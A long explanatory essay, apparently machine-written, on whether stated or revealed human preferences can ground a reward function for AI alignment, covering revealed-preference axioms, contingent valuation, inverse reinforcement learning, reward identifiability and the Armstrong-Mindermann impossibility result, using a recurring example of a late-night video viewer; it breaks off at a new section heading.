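# Human preference elicitation for AI alignment: can stated or revealed preferences ground a reward function?

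## What are stated and revealed preferences, and what would it mean to ground a reward function in them?

Preference elicitation is the practice of finding out what people want, either by asking them or by watching what they choose. Economists, psychologists and market researchers have worked on it since the first half of the twentieth century, and more recently so have researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Designers train or program many AI systems to maximise a total score over time. The reward function determines that score by assigning a number to each situation or action. If designers want the system to serve people, those people's preferences are the obvious guide to what should earn a high number.

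A stated preference is what a person says they want, in an answer, a rating, an instruction or a written goal. A revealed preference is what a person's choices imply they want, assuming they choose what they prefer. The two often agree, but they can conflict. For example, a person might say they want to be asleep by eleven but watch videos instead on 73% of nights. An assistant in charge of this person's evenings would turn the screen off at eleven if its designers based its reward function on the stated preference, but would line up the next video if they based it on the viewing record.

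### Revealed preference

Economists once explained choices by assuming that people bought whatever would please them most, but nobody could measure the pleasure. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), he wanted to remove mental states from the theory, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Most economists kept his method of studying preferences through choices, but they still treat a preference as something in the mind for which choices are evidence.

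Revealed preference theory starts from a consistency rule called Samuelson's weak axiom. If a person picks X when Y was available, they must not pick Y over X on another occasion when both are available. Someone could obey this rule for every pair of options and still choose in a longer circle, taking X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Sakai (2022), in *Consumer Decisions and Revealed Preference*, credits Hendrik Houthakker with the strong axiom, which rules out circles of any length.

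In a shop, the available options are the baskets a shopper can afford at current prices. Suppose bread costs $2 and milk $1, and a shopper spends $9 on four loaves and one bottle. One loaf and four bottles would have cost only $6, so if more is better, the shopper must strictly prefer the basket with more bread. The next week the prices swap, and the shopper spends $9 on one loaf and four bottles, although the first week's basket would now cost $6. Together, the purchases imply that each basket is better than the other. No utility function (a rule that gives every basket a number, such that the shopper always buys the affordable basket with the highest number) can account for both purchases if larger baskets get larger numbers.

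The general test is called the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) presents it as a ban on any series of purchases in which the shopper could each time have afforded the next basket, and at the end could have bought the first basket with money to spare. A person who maximises utility never produces such a series. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the surprising converse, that whenever a record of purchases passes the test, some continuous and steadily increasing utility function accounts for every purchase in it.

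The proof also shows how to build the function. For each purchase *t*, made at prices p_t, find a number u_t for the basket x_t and a positive number λ_t for what an extra dollar was worth at that moment, such that for every pair of purchases

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t · (x_s − x_t).

The utility of basket *s* can exceed that of basket *t* by at most the extra cost of *s* at the prices of purchase *t*, multiplied by the utility of a unit of money at that purchase. Linear programming can find utilities and values of money that satisfy this limit for every pair of purchases, or show that none exist. Each purchase then sets an upper limit on the utility of any other basket, and the lowest of these limits is used as that basket's utility.

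An observer who has run this test may conclude that the person acts as if maximising some utility function, but can't tell which one, since any relabelling of the numbers that keeps their order fits equally well. The test also assumes that more is better. Without that assumption, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a constant utility function fits any record of purchases, because a person who is indifferent to everything might buy anything. So the observer has to assume something about what people want before any purchase can count against a hypothesis.

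Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, measured how far the choices of 38 consumers departed from utility maximisation and found that they came very close to it. The sample is small, and consistent choices are not necessarily good ones, since a person with a steady bad habit also chooses consistently. Inconsistent choices can be sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a visitor who stays at a friend's house for tea rather than going home, but who goes home on the next visit when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Choosing home over tea only when cocaine is on offer violates the weak axiom, but the visitor chose differently because the offer revealed something new about the friend.

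### Stated preference

People's choices don't reveal how much they value things they never get to choose. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef off Alaska and released 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. An economist can infer what the water is worth to boaters and anglers from what they do. This method doesn't work for people who minded the damage but would never go near the sound, because nothing in their behaviour shows that they minded.

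The State of Alaska therefore commissioned a survey, which Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) describe in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*. Interviewers visited a national sample of households and spent almost half of each 40-minute interview explaining what the spill had done, how a programme could prevent another and how the household would pay. They then asked whether the respondent would vote for the programme if it cost the household a specified sum in a one-off tax. They asked again with a higher figure if the answer was yes, or a lower one if it was no. To err on the low side, the researchers counted "don't know" as a no and showed nobody pictures of oiled birds. The result was still about $3 billion for the American public. Economists who counted only the lost days of recreation in the sound estimated about $4 million.

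In contingent valuation, researchers ask people about their willingness to pay for a single described change. In a choice experiment, respondents pick between options that differ in several features at once, such as price, travel time and comfort. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) reports that researchers had completed at least 7,500 stated-preference studies by 2011, in transport, health and marketing as well as the environment.

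An old complaint against all stated-preference methods is that what people say in a survey may not match what they would do. "Ask a hypothetical question and you will get a hypothetical response," the economist Anthony Scott wrote in 1965. An early test gave the complaint partial support. In 1979 Richard Bishop and Thomas Heberlein compared what goose hunters said about their hunting permits with what they did when offered cash. The hunters overstated the price at which they would sell by roughly 60%, but their stated willingness to pay was close to an estimate based on what hunters spent on travel. The form of the question mattered, and survey designers have worked on it since. Carson and colleagues argue that a single yes-or-no vote on a policy at a fixed cost gives respondents no reason to misstate their preferences, so long as the government can make everyone pay if the policy goes ahead.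 This format addresses strategic answers but doesn't help when respondents have no settled view to report.

We can treat a person's answer about what they want either as behaviour, a choice of words comparable to a choice of groceries, or as a report by someone with privileged access to their own mind. On the first view, the sleepy viewer has merely made two kinds of choice that are inconsistent. On the second, the viewer may know something about their own wants that no record of their evenings contains.

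### States, actions, reward and return

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, has its own vocabulary for decisions. A state is the situation at a given moment: half past ten, phone in hand, an early start tomorrow. An action is something the agent can do there, such as playing another video or putting the phone away. A policy is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation. The reward function gives a number r to each state and action, and the return is the sum of these numbers over time, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

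return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The best policy is the one with the highest expected return. Suppose another hour of videos gives a reward of 1 tonight and −2 tomorrow, because of tiredness, while sleep gives 0 on both days. With γ at 0.9, watching returns 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so the best policy is to sleep. With γ at 0.4, watching returns 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the best policy is to watch. The rewards are the same, so a designer who wants to capture a preference between videos and sleep has to get the discount factor right as well.

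Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts economists, who focus on recovering people's objectives from data and get the best policy as a by-product, with engineers, who take the objective as given and focus on computing a policy. Grounding a reward function in preferences means first recovering the objective from data about people, then computing a policy for it.

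### When preferences fit into a number

A utility function that ranks a finite set of options by a person's preferences exists if those preferences meet only two conditions, as Columbia University lecture slides prove by induction. The person must be able to compare any two options (completeness), and if they consider A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, they must consider A at least as good as C (transitivity). The function's numbers show only the ranking, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 represent the same preferences.

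An agent that acts under uncertainty needs more than a ranking of outcomes, because it has to weigh a small chance of something excellent against the certainty of something middling. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences over lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes, and added two conditions to completeness and transitivity. Independence requires that if A is at least as good as B, then a coin flip between A and C is at least as good as the same flip between B and C, for any C and any weighting of the coin. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. A person whose preferences meet all four conditions ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Only the zero and the unit of the utility scale can be chosen freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

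Continuity also provides a way to measure utility. We can assign "asleep at eleven" a utility of 1 and "up until two" a utility of 0. If the person finds "asleep at midnight" exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of the first and a 30% chance of the second, then "asleep at midnight" has a utility of 0.7.

Ordinary goals can break these conditions. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows this for goals with a constraint. Suppose the viewer wants as much video as possible, provided that sleep averages at least seven hours. Plan A offers seven hours of sleep and one of video, and plan B offers six and two. B breaks the rule, so the viewer prefers A. Now suppose a fair coin decides between each plan and a night of eight hours' sleep and no video. The mixture with A averages seven and a half hours of sleep and half an hour of video, while the mixture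 with B averages seven hours of sleep and one hour of video. Both keep the rule, so the viewer now prefers the mixture with B because it has more video. This reversal violates independence, so no utility function can express the goal by its expected value.

Even a proper utility function is not yet a reward function. Utility belongs to a whole history of events, while reward arrives one step at a time. It is always possible to define the reward for a step as the utility it adds to everything so far, but then the agent must remember everything so far. Bowling and colleagues ask when a reward that depends on the latest step alone will do, and the answer is a fifth condition, which they name temporal γ-indifference. Put the same step *t* in front of two possible histories. The strength of the preference between them may shrink, by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, but it may not change in any other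 way. Preferences satisfy all five conditions exactly when the utility of a step followed by a history *h* breaks up as

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

which is the discounted sum of reinforcement learning. The reward r is then unique except for its unit.

A viewer who wants to watch videos on exactly one of Monday and Tuesday fails the fifth condition. If they watched on Monday, they prefer to sleep on Tuesday, but if they slept on Monday, they prefer to watch. This fails the condition because shrinking a preference cannot reverse it. The usual fix is to enlarge the state so that Tuesday's state includes whether they watched on Monday. This works here, but if a goal depends on a long past, the state must include all of that past.

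These results concern goals and assume that the goals are already known. Psychologists have documented many ways in which human choices violate the four classical conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people express a goal is separate from how they behave in pursuing it. This defends the theorem but doesn't help an observer who has only the behaviour to go on. Lambert goes further in *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models from human feedback, saying that essentially none of the four conditions is true of the preferences involved in such training.

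### From how often to how much

The viewer sleeps on 27% of nights and watches on the rest. Under the weak axiom, someone who picks differently from the same two options is either indifferent between them or inconsistent. AI researchers usually assume noise instead. In the most common model, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out before criticising it, people choose better options more often without always choosing the best. This is Boltzmann-rational choice, after a formula from statistical physics:

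P(c) ∝ exp(β U(c)).

Here P(c) is the probability of choosing option c, U(c) is its expected utility, and β is a rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the choice of the best option approaches certainty. With only two options the formula reduces to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(A) − U(B)))).

So how often a person chooses an option measures how much better they find it than the alternative. For the viewer, the odds of watching are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. With β set to 1, watching therefore has a reward one unit higher than sleeping. With β set to 2, the same nights would give a difference of only half a unit, so the inferred reward can depend heavily on the assumptions used to calculate it.

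If β is 1 and rewards replace utilities, the two-option formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 to turn paired comparisons into scores. Lambert calls it the backbone of reward modelling. Language model developers use it to train a network to score outputs, based on people's judgments of which of two answers is better.

The formula makes the odds between two options independent of the other options available. This property, which goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce, is known to produce odd predictions. Suppose the viewer installs a second video app identical to the first. Each app is now favored over sleeping by 2.7 to 1, so the predicted share of nights with sleep drops from 27% to about 16%, although nothing the viewer cares about has changed.

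Researchers apply the same formula to what people say. If someone asked the viewer each morning whether sleeping by eleven or watching videos is better, and the viewer said "sleep" nine times out of ten, the formula would put sleep about 2.2 units ahead. It would then have produced two reward functions for the same person that rank sleep and videos in opposite orders.

### Three senses of "ground"

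Grounding a reward function in preferences means justifying it with preference data, but people may have quite different justifications in mind when they use the phrase.

In the least demanding sense, a reward function is grounded if it predicts people's choices when combined with a model of how they choose. This is all a video service needs to forecast demand. For the viewer, a one-unit advantage for watching gives a 73% chance of watching on any night, and it passes a fair test if the viewer also watches on about 73% of nights next month.

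A reward function is identified if no other would fit the data equally well. Rawat describes identification as the defining challenge of econometrics, where rival models can agree on every observation. Some differences between reward functions are harmless (doubling every reward, for instance, never changes which policy is best), but others matter a great deal once a machine starts to act. The viewer's record of staying up on 73% of nights fits both a person who enjoys videos more than rest and one who would rather sleep but cannot put the phone down. If an assistant offers to lock the phone at eleven, the first will be annoyed and the second grateful, but the record contains no nights with a lock, so it cannot show which person the viewer is.

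A reward function has authority if it captures what the person has reason to want, meaning that satisfying it is good for them or is what they would endorse. Predicting their choices accurately does not establish this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to doubt that one notion of preference could both predict choices and provide authority. Choices express everything that moves a person, including concern for others, ideas of justice and loyalty to custom, whereas a person's welfare depends on how their own life goes. A notion of preference closely linked to choice will therefore be only loosely linked to welfare. If the viewer stays up until two to comfort a friend, the choice accurately reflects what they prefer but is a poor guide to what is good for their rest, even though they may endorse it.

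## Can a reward function be read off a person's behaviour?

How far an observer can narrow down the reward functions behind a person's choices depends on what the observer can assume about the person. The most favourable case is a person who knows what every action leads to and always picks the best one.

### A person who chooses perfectly

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and computes a policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the observer sees optimal behaviour, and described the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal.

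The set of reward functions that make a person's behaviour optimal always includes a useless one. If every action earns 0 in every state, every policy has a return of 0, so whatever the person does is optimal. A constant utility function fits any record of purchases for the same reason. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this works badly on real demonstrations, because people are inconsistent and care about things the observer has not measured. There may be no reward function under which their behaviour is clearly best.

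The method that largely replaced it comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to learn what taxi drivers look for in a route. They described each route by a list of features f, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and gave each feature a weight θ. The reward of a route is the weighted sum θ·f, and

P(route) ∝ exp(θ·f(route)).

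This is the Boltzmann-rational formula applied to whole routes. Many probability distributions over routes have the same average features as the recorded trips. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, or the most evenly spread, so that routes differ in probability only when their features differ. To fit the weights, a computer starts with a guess and calculates the average motorway distance, number of left turns and other features that those weights predict. It then raises the weight of any feature that real drivers use more than predicted, lowers the weight of any they use less, and repeats until the averages match.

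The data came from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks on a network of over 300,000 road segments. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403. Given the start and end of a trip, the model predicted a route that shared 79% of its distance with the real one on average, compared with 72% for a model that picks the fastest route. Google has since applied the same family of methods to 110 million trips, and Rawat and Rust report that the recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

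Inverse reinforcement learning can ground a reward function in the sense of predicting choices, at least for driving, but it doesn't guarantee that the function captures what the drivers want. If the drivers' reward is a weighted sum of route features, a model whose routes match theirs on the average of each feature will get as much reward on average as they do, even if its weights are wrong.

### Potential shaping

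Suppose the late-night viewer chooses perfectly and has the same rewards as before: 1 for an hour of videos, −2 for the tired morning after, and 0 for sleeping and for waking rested. With γ at 0.9, watching has a return of −0.8, so the viewer sleeps.

An observer might instead suppose that watching is worth −0.8 in itself and that tired mornings are worth 0. The total return from watching is still −0.8, so the viewer still sleeps. The original rewards describe someone who likes videos and hates being tired, while the altered rewards describe someone who finds videos slightly unpleasant and doesn't mind being tired.

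The general recipe for such alterations is potential shaping. Take any function h that gives a number, the potential, to each state, and define

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where s′ is the next state and E averages over the states that action a might lead to. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state the person enters and subtracts the potential of the state they leave. Over a whole history these terms cancel in pairs, except for the potential of the starting state. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. In the viewer's case, the potential is −2 for a tired morning and 0 for everything else. Watching becomes 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, and the tired morning becomes −2 + 2 = 0.

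Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the exact extent of this ambiguity. If a person is Boltzmann-rational and the observer knows their policy completely, the reward functions that fit the policy differ only by potential shaping and by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. These reward functions all rank policies in the same order, so a machine that acts in the same environment with the same discount factor can use any of them.

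A perfect chooser's behaviour reveals less about their reward function than a Boltzmann-rational person's does. Perfect choices show which action is best but not how much worse the others are, so two reward functions can have the same best policy but value every other policy differently. A Boltzmann-rational person makes a mistake less often the more reward it loses, so the frequency of each mistake shows how much reward it loses.

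### A change of environment

On Friday night, watching no longer leads to a tired morning because the viewer can lie in the next day. Watching now returns 1 on the original rewards, so the viewer should watch. It still returns −0.8 on the altered rewards, so an assistant that had learned them would switch the screen off on the only night of the week the viewer wanted to watch. The altered rewards also fail when the discount factor changes. With γ at 0.4, watching returns 0.2 on the original rewards and −0.8 on the altered ones.

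Even a small change in the environment can do a lot of harm. Skalse and Abate proved that if the consequences of actions differ at all between the old and new environments, some of the rewards that fit the old behaviour perfectly are as far apart in the new environment as the scale allows. This happens because potentials can be arbitrarily large. If the tired morning has a potential of 1,000 instead of −2, watching becomes worth 901 and the tired morning −1,002, but the return is still 901 − 901.8 = −0.8. If one late night in a hundred then happens to leave the viewer rested, watching returns about 8.2 on these rewards and −0.78 on the original ones, so the two sets of rewards lead to opposite advice.

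A designer could rule out rewards in the hundreds by preferring small numbers, but this would not rule out the first alteration, in which no number is larger than in the original.

More varied observation does help. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that watching a Boltzmann-style chooser in two environments with sufficiently different consequences identifies the reward up to a constant. Suppose the viewer is Boltzmann-rational with β at 1, and watches on 31% of work nights and 73% of Fridays. The natural logarithms of the odds of watching are −0.8 and 1. The observer can infer from the Fridays that watching is worth 1 more than sleeping, and then from the work nights that a tired morning is worth (−0.8 − 1)/0.9 = −2. This recovers the original rewards, provided the observer assumes that sleeping and waking rested are worth 0.

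Another option is to restrict the form of the reward. Rawat and Rust describe how Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged ant to walk by imitation and then disabled two of its legs. The imitating ant failed completely. When the researchers used a method that learns the shaping term separately and discards it, the ant could use the remaining reward to learn a new way of crawling. The proof that this method finds the right reward assumes that the outcome of each action is certain and that reward depends only on the state. Economists seldom accept the second assumption, because people often care about what they do as well as the state they end up in.

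### What economists can recover

Economists studied the same problem separately, under the name dynamic discrete choice, and they have practical reasons to care about new environments. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation, so past data can't show directly what a tax cut would do. In a study that Rawat and Rust cite, Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish drivers wanted under the high tax and used the estimates to predict how they would behave under other taxes. Those predictions could have been wrong if the estimated rewards fitted the old behaviour without capturing what drivers wanted.

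In these models people don't make mistakes. Their choices look random because they know things the observer doesn't, such as how tired they are tonight. If these hidden influences follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities have the same exponential form as Boltzmann-rational choice. So the 27% of nights when the viewer chooses sleep may be lapses by someone who is better off watching, or nights when sleep was better. An assistant would correct the viewer in the first case and leave them alone in the second.

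The choice probabilities give the observer one kind of equation:

log(π(a|s) / π(a′|s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Q(s, a) is the action's value, which combines its immediate reward with the discounted value of everything that follows and is measured in a unit set by the hidden influences. The equation contains only differences between action values, so choices can't determine the values themselves or how much of a value is immediate reward. There are also far fewer equations than unknowns. With ten states and two actions, the observer has ten choice probabilities but, by Rawat and Rust's count, 211 unknowns: the discount factor, the rewards, and the person's beliefs about where each action leads.

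It is easy to find a reward function that fits a person's behaviour perfectly without explaining it. One such function sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of the proportion of times the person takes it, which for the viewer gives about −0.31 for watching and −1.31 for sleeping. This method reproduces the viewer's record exactly, as it would any other record.

To narrow down the reward function, economists usually fix the reward of one action in every state. In a study of readers of serialised fiction, Lee and colleagues assumed that a reader who quits a series gets nothing further from it. This let them separate the pleasure of the current chapter from the hope of better ones to come. Rawat and Rust warn that this kind of assumption is "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model can fit the observed choices perfectly and still mispredict what people do when circumstances change.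 Some predictions don't depend on the assumption, because they are the same under every reward function that fits the data.

### Choices also depend on beliefs

Behaviour alone provides too few constraints to determine a reward function, which is a version of an older objection to revealed preference. Amartya Sen criticised economists in 1973 for equating choice with preference, and the philosopher Daniel Hausman has since focused the objection on beliefs. People choose according to what they think will happen, so a choice reveals a preference only to someone who knows what the person believed.

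Suppose the viewer wrongly thinks that a late night leads to a tired morning only half the time. The viewer then expects watching to be worth 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1, and watches. An observer who knows that a video is worth 1, and who assumes that the viewer understands the consequences, will conclude that the reward for a tired morning is above about −1.1, when it is really −2. An assistant that learned this reward would keep lining up videos, although the viewer lacks accurate information about how often late nights lead to tired mornings.

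To infer rewards from choices, economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Researchers can also fix the reward and solve for the beliefs, as Anderson and colleagues did with professional tennis players. A server presumably wants to win the game, so a win can count as 1 and a loss as 0. With some further assumptions about the form of players' beliefs, the direction of their serves then shows what they believe about their chances. Either way, researchers must get the beliefs or the reward from something other than the recorded choices. For most of what an AI assistant would need to know, neither is as obvious as in tennis.

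### Planners and rewards

So far we have assumed that people do their best, or close to it, given what they believe. But people also procrastinate, forget, and give in to temptation. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer from behaviour without assuming anything about how well the person pursues their goals.

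They allow the observer to know everything else. The observer understands the environment perfectly and knows the person's full policy, even for states that never arise. Further watching would be pointless, since the observer can already predict every action. The task is to split the policy into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which is whatever turns wants into behaviour, biases and mistakes included. A pair of planner and reward is compatible with the policy π if

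p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner makes them compatible. The proof uses a planner that returns π for every reward function. A person's behaviour is therefore compatible with wanting above all to be woken by a fire alarm at three every morning, but being very bad at arranging it.

Three compatible pairs are especially easy to build for any policy:

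- The reward is 0 everywhere, and the planner returns the observed policy regardless. The person wants nothing and acts out of fixed habit.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. The person is perfectly irrational and hates everything they do.

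Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. They fit the person's behaviour as well as any sensible account does, and watching the person in more environments can't tell them apart, because the full policy already covers every environment. More environments can, however, help distinguish reward functions that differ only by potential shaping.

A machine that must act under this uncertainty can do very badly. Its regret is the gap between the return of the best policy under the person's true reward and the return of the policy the machine follows. For any policy, some compatible reward function makes this regret at least half of the greatest regret possible. Everitt and colleagues proved a bound of this form in 2017 for machines that receive corrupted rewards. The bound follows from the reward function R with the widest gap between its best and worst policies. The machine's policy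 falls somewhere in that gap. Its distance from the top is its regret if the person wants R, and its distance from the bottom is its regret if the person wants −R. The two distances add up to the whole gap, so at least one is half of it or more. The bound doesn't show how likely this worst case is, but an observer can't call it unlikely without some reason to favour certain pairs over others.

### Three accounts of the same evenings

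Each of the following pairs predicts the viewer's 73% of nights with videos exactly, and each calls for a different assistant.

| Account | Reward | Planner | What would help at eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | Watching is worth 1 more than sleeping | Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 | Lining up the next video |
| Compulsion | Sleeping is worth 1 more than watching | Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, after adding 2 to the value of whatever is on the screen | Locking the phone |
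| Habit | Watching and sleeping are worth the same | Watches on 73% of nights whatever the reward | Nothing in particular |

Offering the viewer a lock for the phone would not settle the matter. Suppose the viewer accepts the lock at six in the evening and tries to break it at eleven. Someone who favours the compulsion account will say the viewer chose carefully at six and lapsed at eleven. Someone who favours the enjoyment account can reply that the viewer overestimated at six how bad the next morning would be, and judged better at eleven. The viewer's full policy includes both actions but doesn't identify either as the mistake.

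### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that preferring simple explanations, as scientists often do when many theories fit the same data, does not work for choosing among planner-reward pairs that fit the same behaviour. They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward produces the policy and takes very little extra code, so the program for a pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. A program for the policy can also be turned into any of the degenerate pairs with a few more lines. For example, one such pair combines a zero reward with a planner that simply returns the policy. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

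A sensible pair probably needs more, because it has to separate what the person wants from what they do by mistake in every state, and so it contains an exact measure of every bias. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number shifts people's judgment. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to specify how much of each price was due to anchoring and how much to a taste for chocolate. The policy doesn't determine this, and people judge it differently. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When psychologists asked people which choices between gambles were rational, the answers varied, and some participants changed their minds after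 hearing an argument.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this last step is a conjecture backed by examples, though they can prove that the degenerate pairs are simple, given a suitable programming language. Even a small difference in complexity would matter. A standard way to favour simplicity is to halve a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in its program. If the sensible pair is only 20 bits longer than a degenerate one, it starts out about a million times less likely, and observing the person can't change that ratio because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

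Excluding the degenerate pairs would still leave another problem. Any sensible pair has a counterpart in which the sign of the reward is reversed and the planner reverses it again before planning. The counterpart produces the same behaviour, and its program is longer by little more than two minus signs. For the enjoyment account, the counterpart is a viewer for whom sleeping is worth 1 more than watching, but who picks worse options more often than better ones (β = −1) and so still watches on 73% of nights. A preference for simplicity can therefore barely distinguish a person who wants something from one who wants the opposite and is bad at getting it. A machine that chose the wrong explanation would work against the person's wishes.

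Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the result still holds when a program's running time counts as well as its length, with some adjustment to how planners read rewards. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but one could then use the zero reward in half of all states and the do-what-I-do reward in the other half.

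### Ways out

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the correct account of a person and every other account takes millions of characters. Choosing the simplest account would then give the right answer. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this and limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as running a planner on a reward or reversing a sign, take little code. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, although there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". The objection is correct but of little help to a designer, since anyone who could write the special language would already know what the person wants. A less extreme language might build in some general human psychology, so that sensible accounts of people tend to be short. This could work, but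 the language would then contain the designer's assumptions about what people want and where they go wrong.

A more natural reply is that people infer what others want from their behaviour all the time. When someone walks into a glass door, even observers who have never met agree that the person didn't want to. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such agreement is common. But their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people who agree must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. If people share them, designers might be able to give them to a machine too. However, people agree most about cases like the glass door and much less about the viewer's evenings, where an assistant would most need that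 agreement.

Asking the viewer doesn't avoid the problem. A complete policy includes everything the person would say, so "I wish I'd gone to bed" is one more action for the planner to explain. The viewer might mean it, or might say it to seem responsible. An observer who treats it as evidence of what the viewer wants is making a normative assumption, perhaps a good one, that such statements are usually sincere and correct.

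Fairly modest assumptions can considerably narrow the set of possible reward functions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of people who all fall short of the best behaviour. For each person, the designer declares an upper limit on how much their behaviour loses compared with the best. Each declaration rules out some reward functions, and each additional person can rule out more. If the group covers enough different situations, the remaining set can come close to the one a perfect demonstrator would leave, even if nobody in the group is near perfect. This requires the declared limits to be true. On the enjoyment account, the viewer loses an average of 0.27 a night by sometimes sleeping, and on the compulsion account they lose 0.73 by usually watching. A designer who declares a limit of 0.5 therefore rules out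 the compulsion account before observing the viewer on any night.

One could also examine how a person reaches decisions internally. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be judging by the cards, which make her the likely winner. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and be judging by his confidence, which suggests that he has the tens. These goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code and see whether it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are high, or from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are low.

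This is new evidence, since the policy doesn't contain it, and it could count against an account in which the viewer's brain never evaluates sleep. But the observer must know that the variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that chance, and brain signals have no labels. A scan might find one signal that rises when the viewer plans an early night and another that rises when the next video appears, but someone would still have to decide which signal reflects what the viewer wants and which interferes with it.

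### What unlimited data would leave undone

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had reached a similar conclusion in 2015 by considering what he called the easy goal inference problem. The problem assumes unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered this problem wide open, even though it removes the practical obstacles researchers usually worry about.

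Christiano's explanation is that machine learning normally judges a model by how accurately it predicts, and a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces what the person does, errors included. To do better than the person, a machine needs to know which parts of their behaviour to discard, which it can't learn from predictive accuracy. "The error model isn't an afterthought," Christiano writes, "it's the main affair." He doubts that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of their goals would be any easier than describing all of human behaviour. Asking what the brain is optimising wouldn't help either, since the most principled answer is probably reproductive success, which is not what most people would want a machine to maximise for them. He thinks progress in cognitive science may well show that the question was badly defined.

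Christiano thinks the approach works in narrow domains, where people come close to acting rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. His example is driving from one place to another, which fits the results with taxi drivers. He expects the approach to fail for designing a city, running a company or setting policy, where people's decisions have consequences far beyond any simple domain.

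## Do models of human error rescue the inference?

An observer can't infer both a person's goals and their errors from behaviour alone, but can still make assumptions about the errors. Psychologists have described many systematic errors. A designer can build one of them into a model of how the person plans, then use that model to infer the reward function from the person's behaviour.

### Present bias and the blocker

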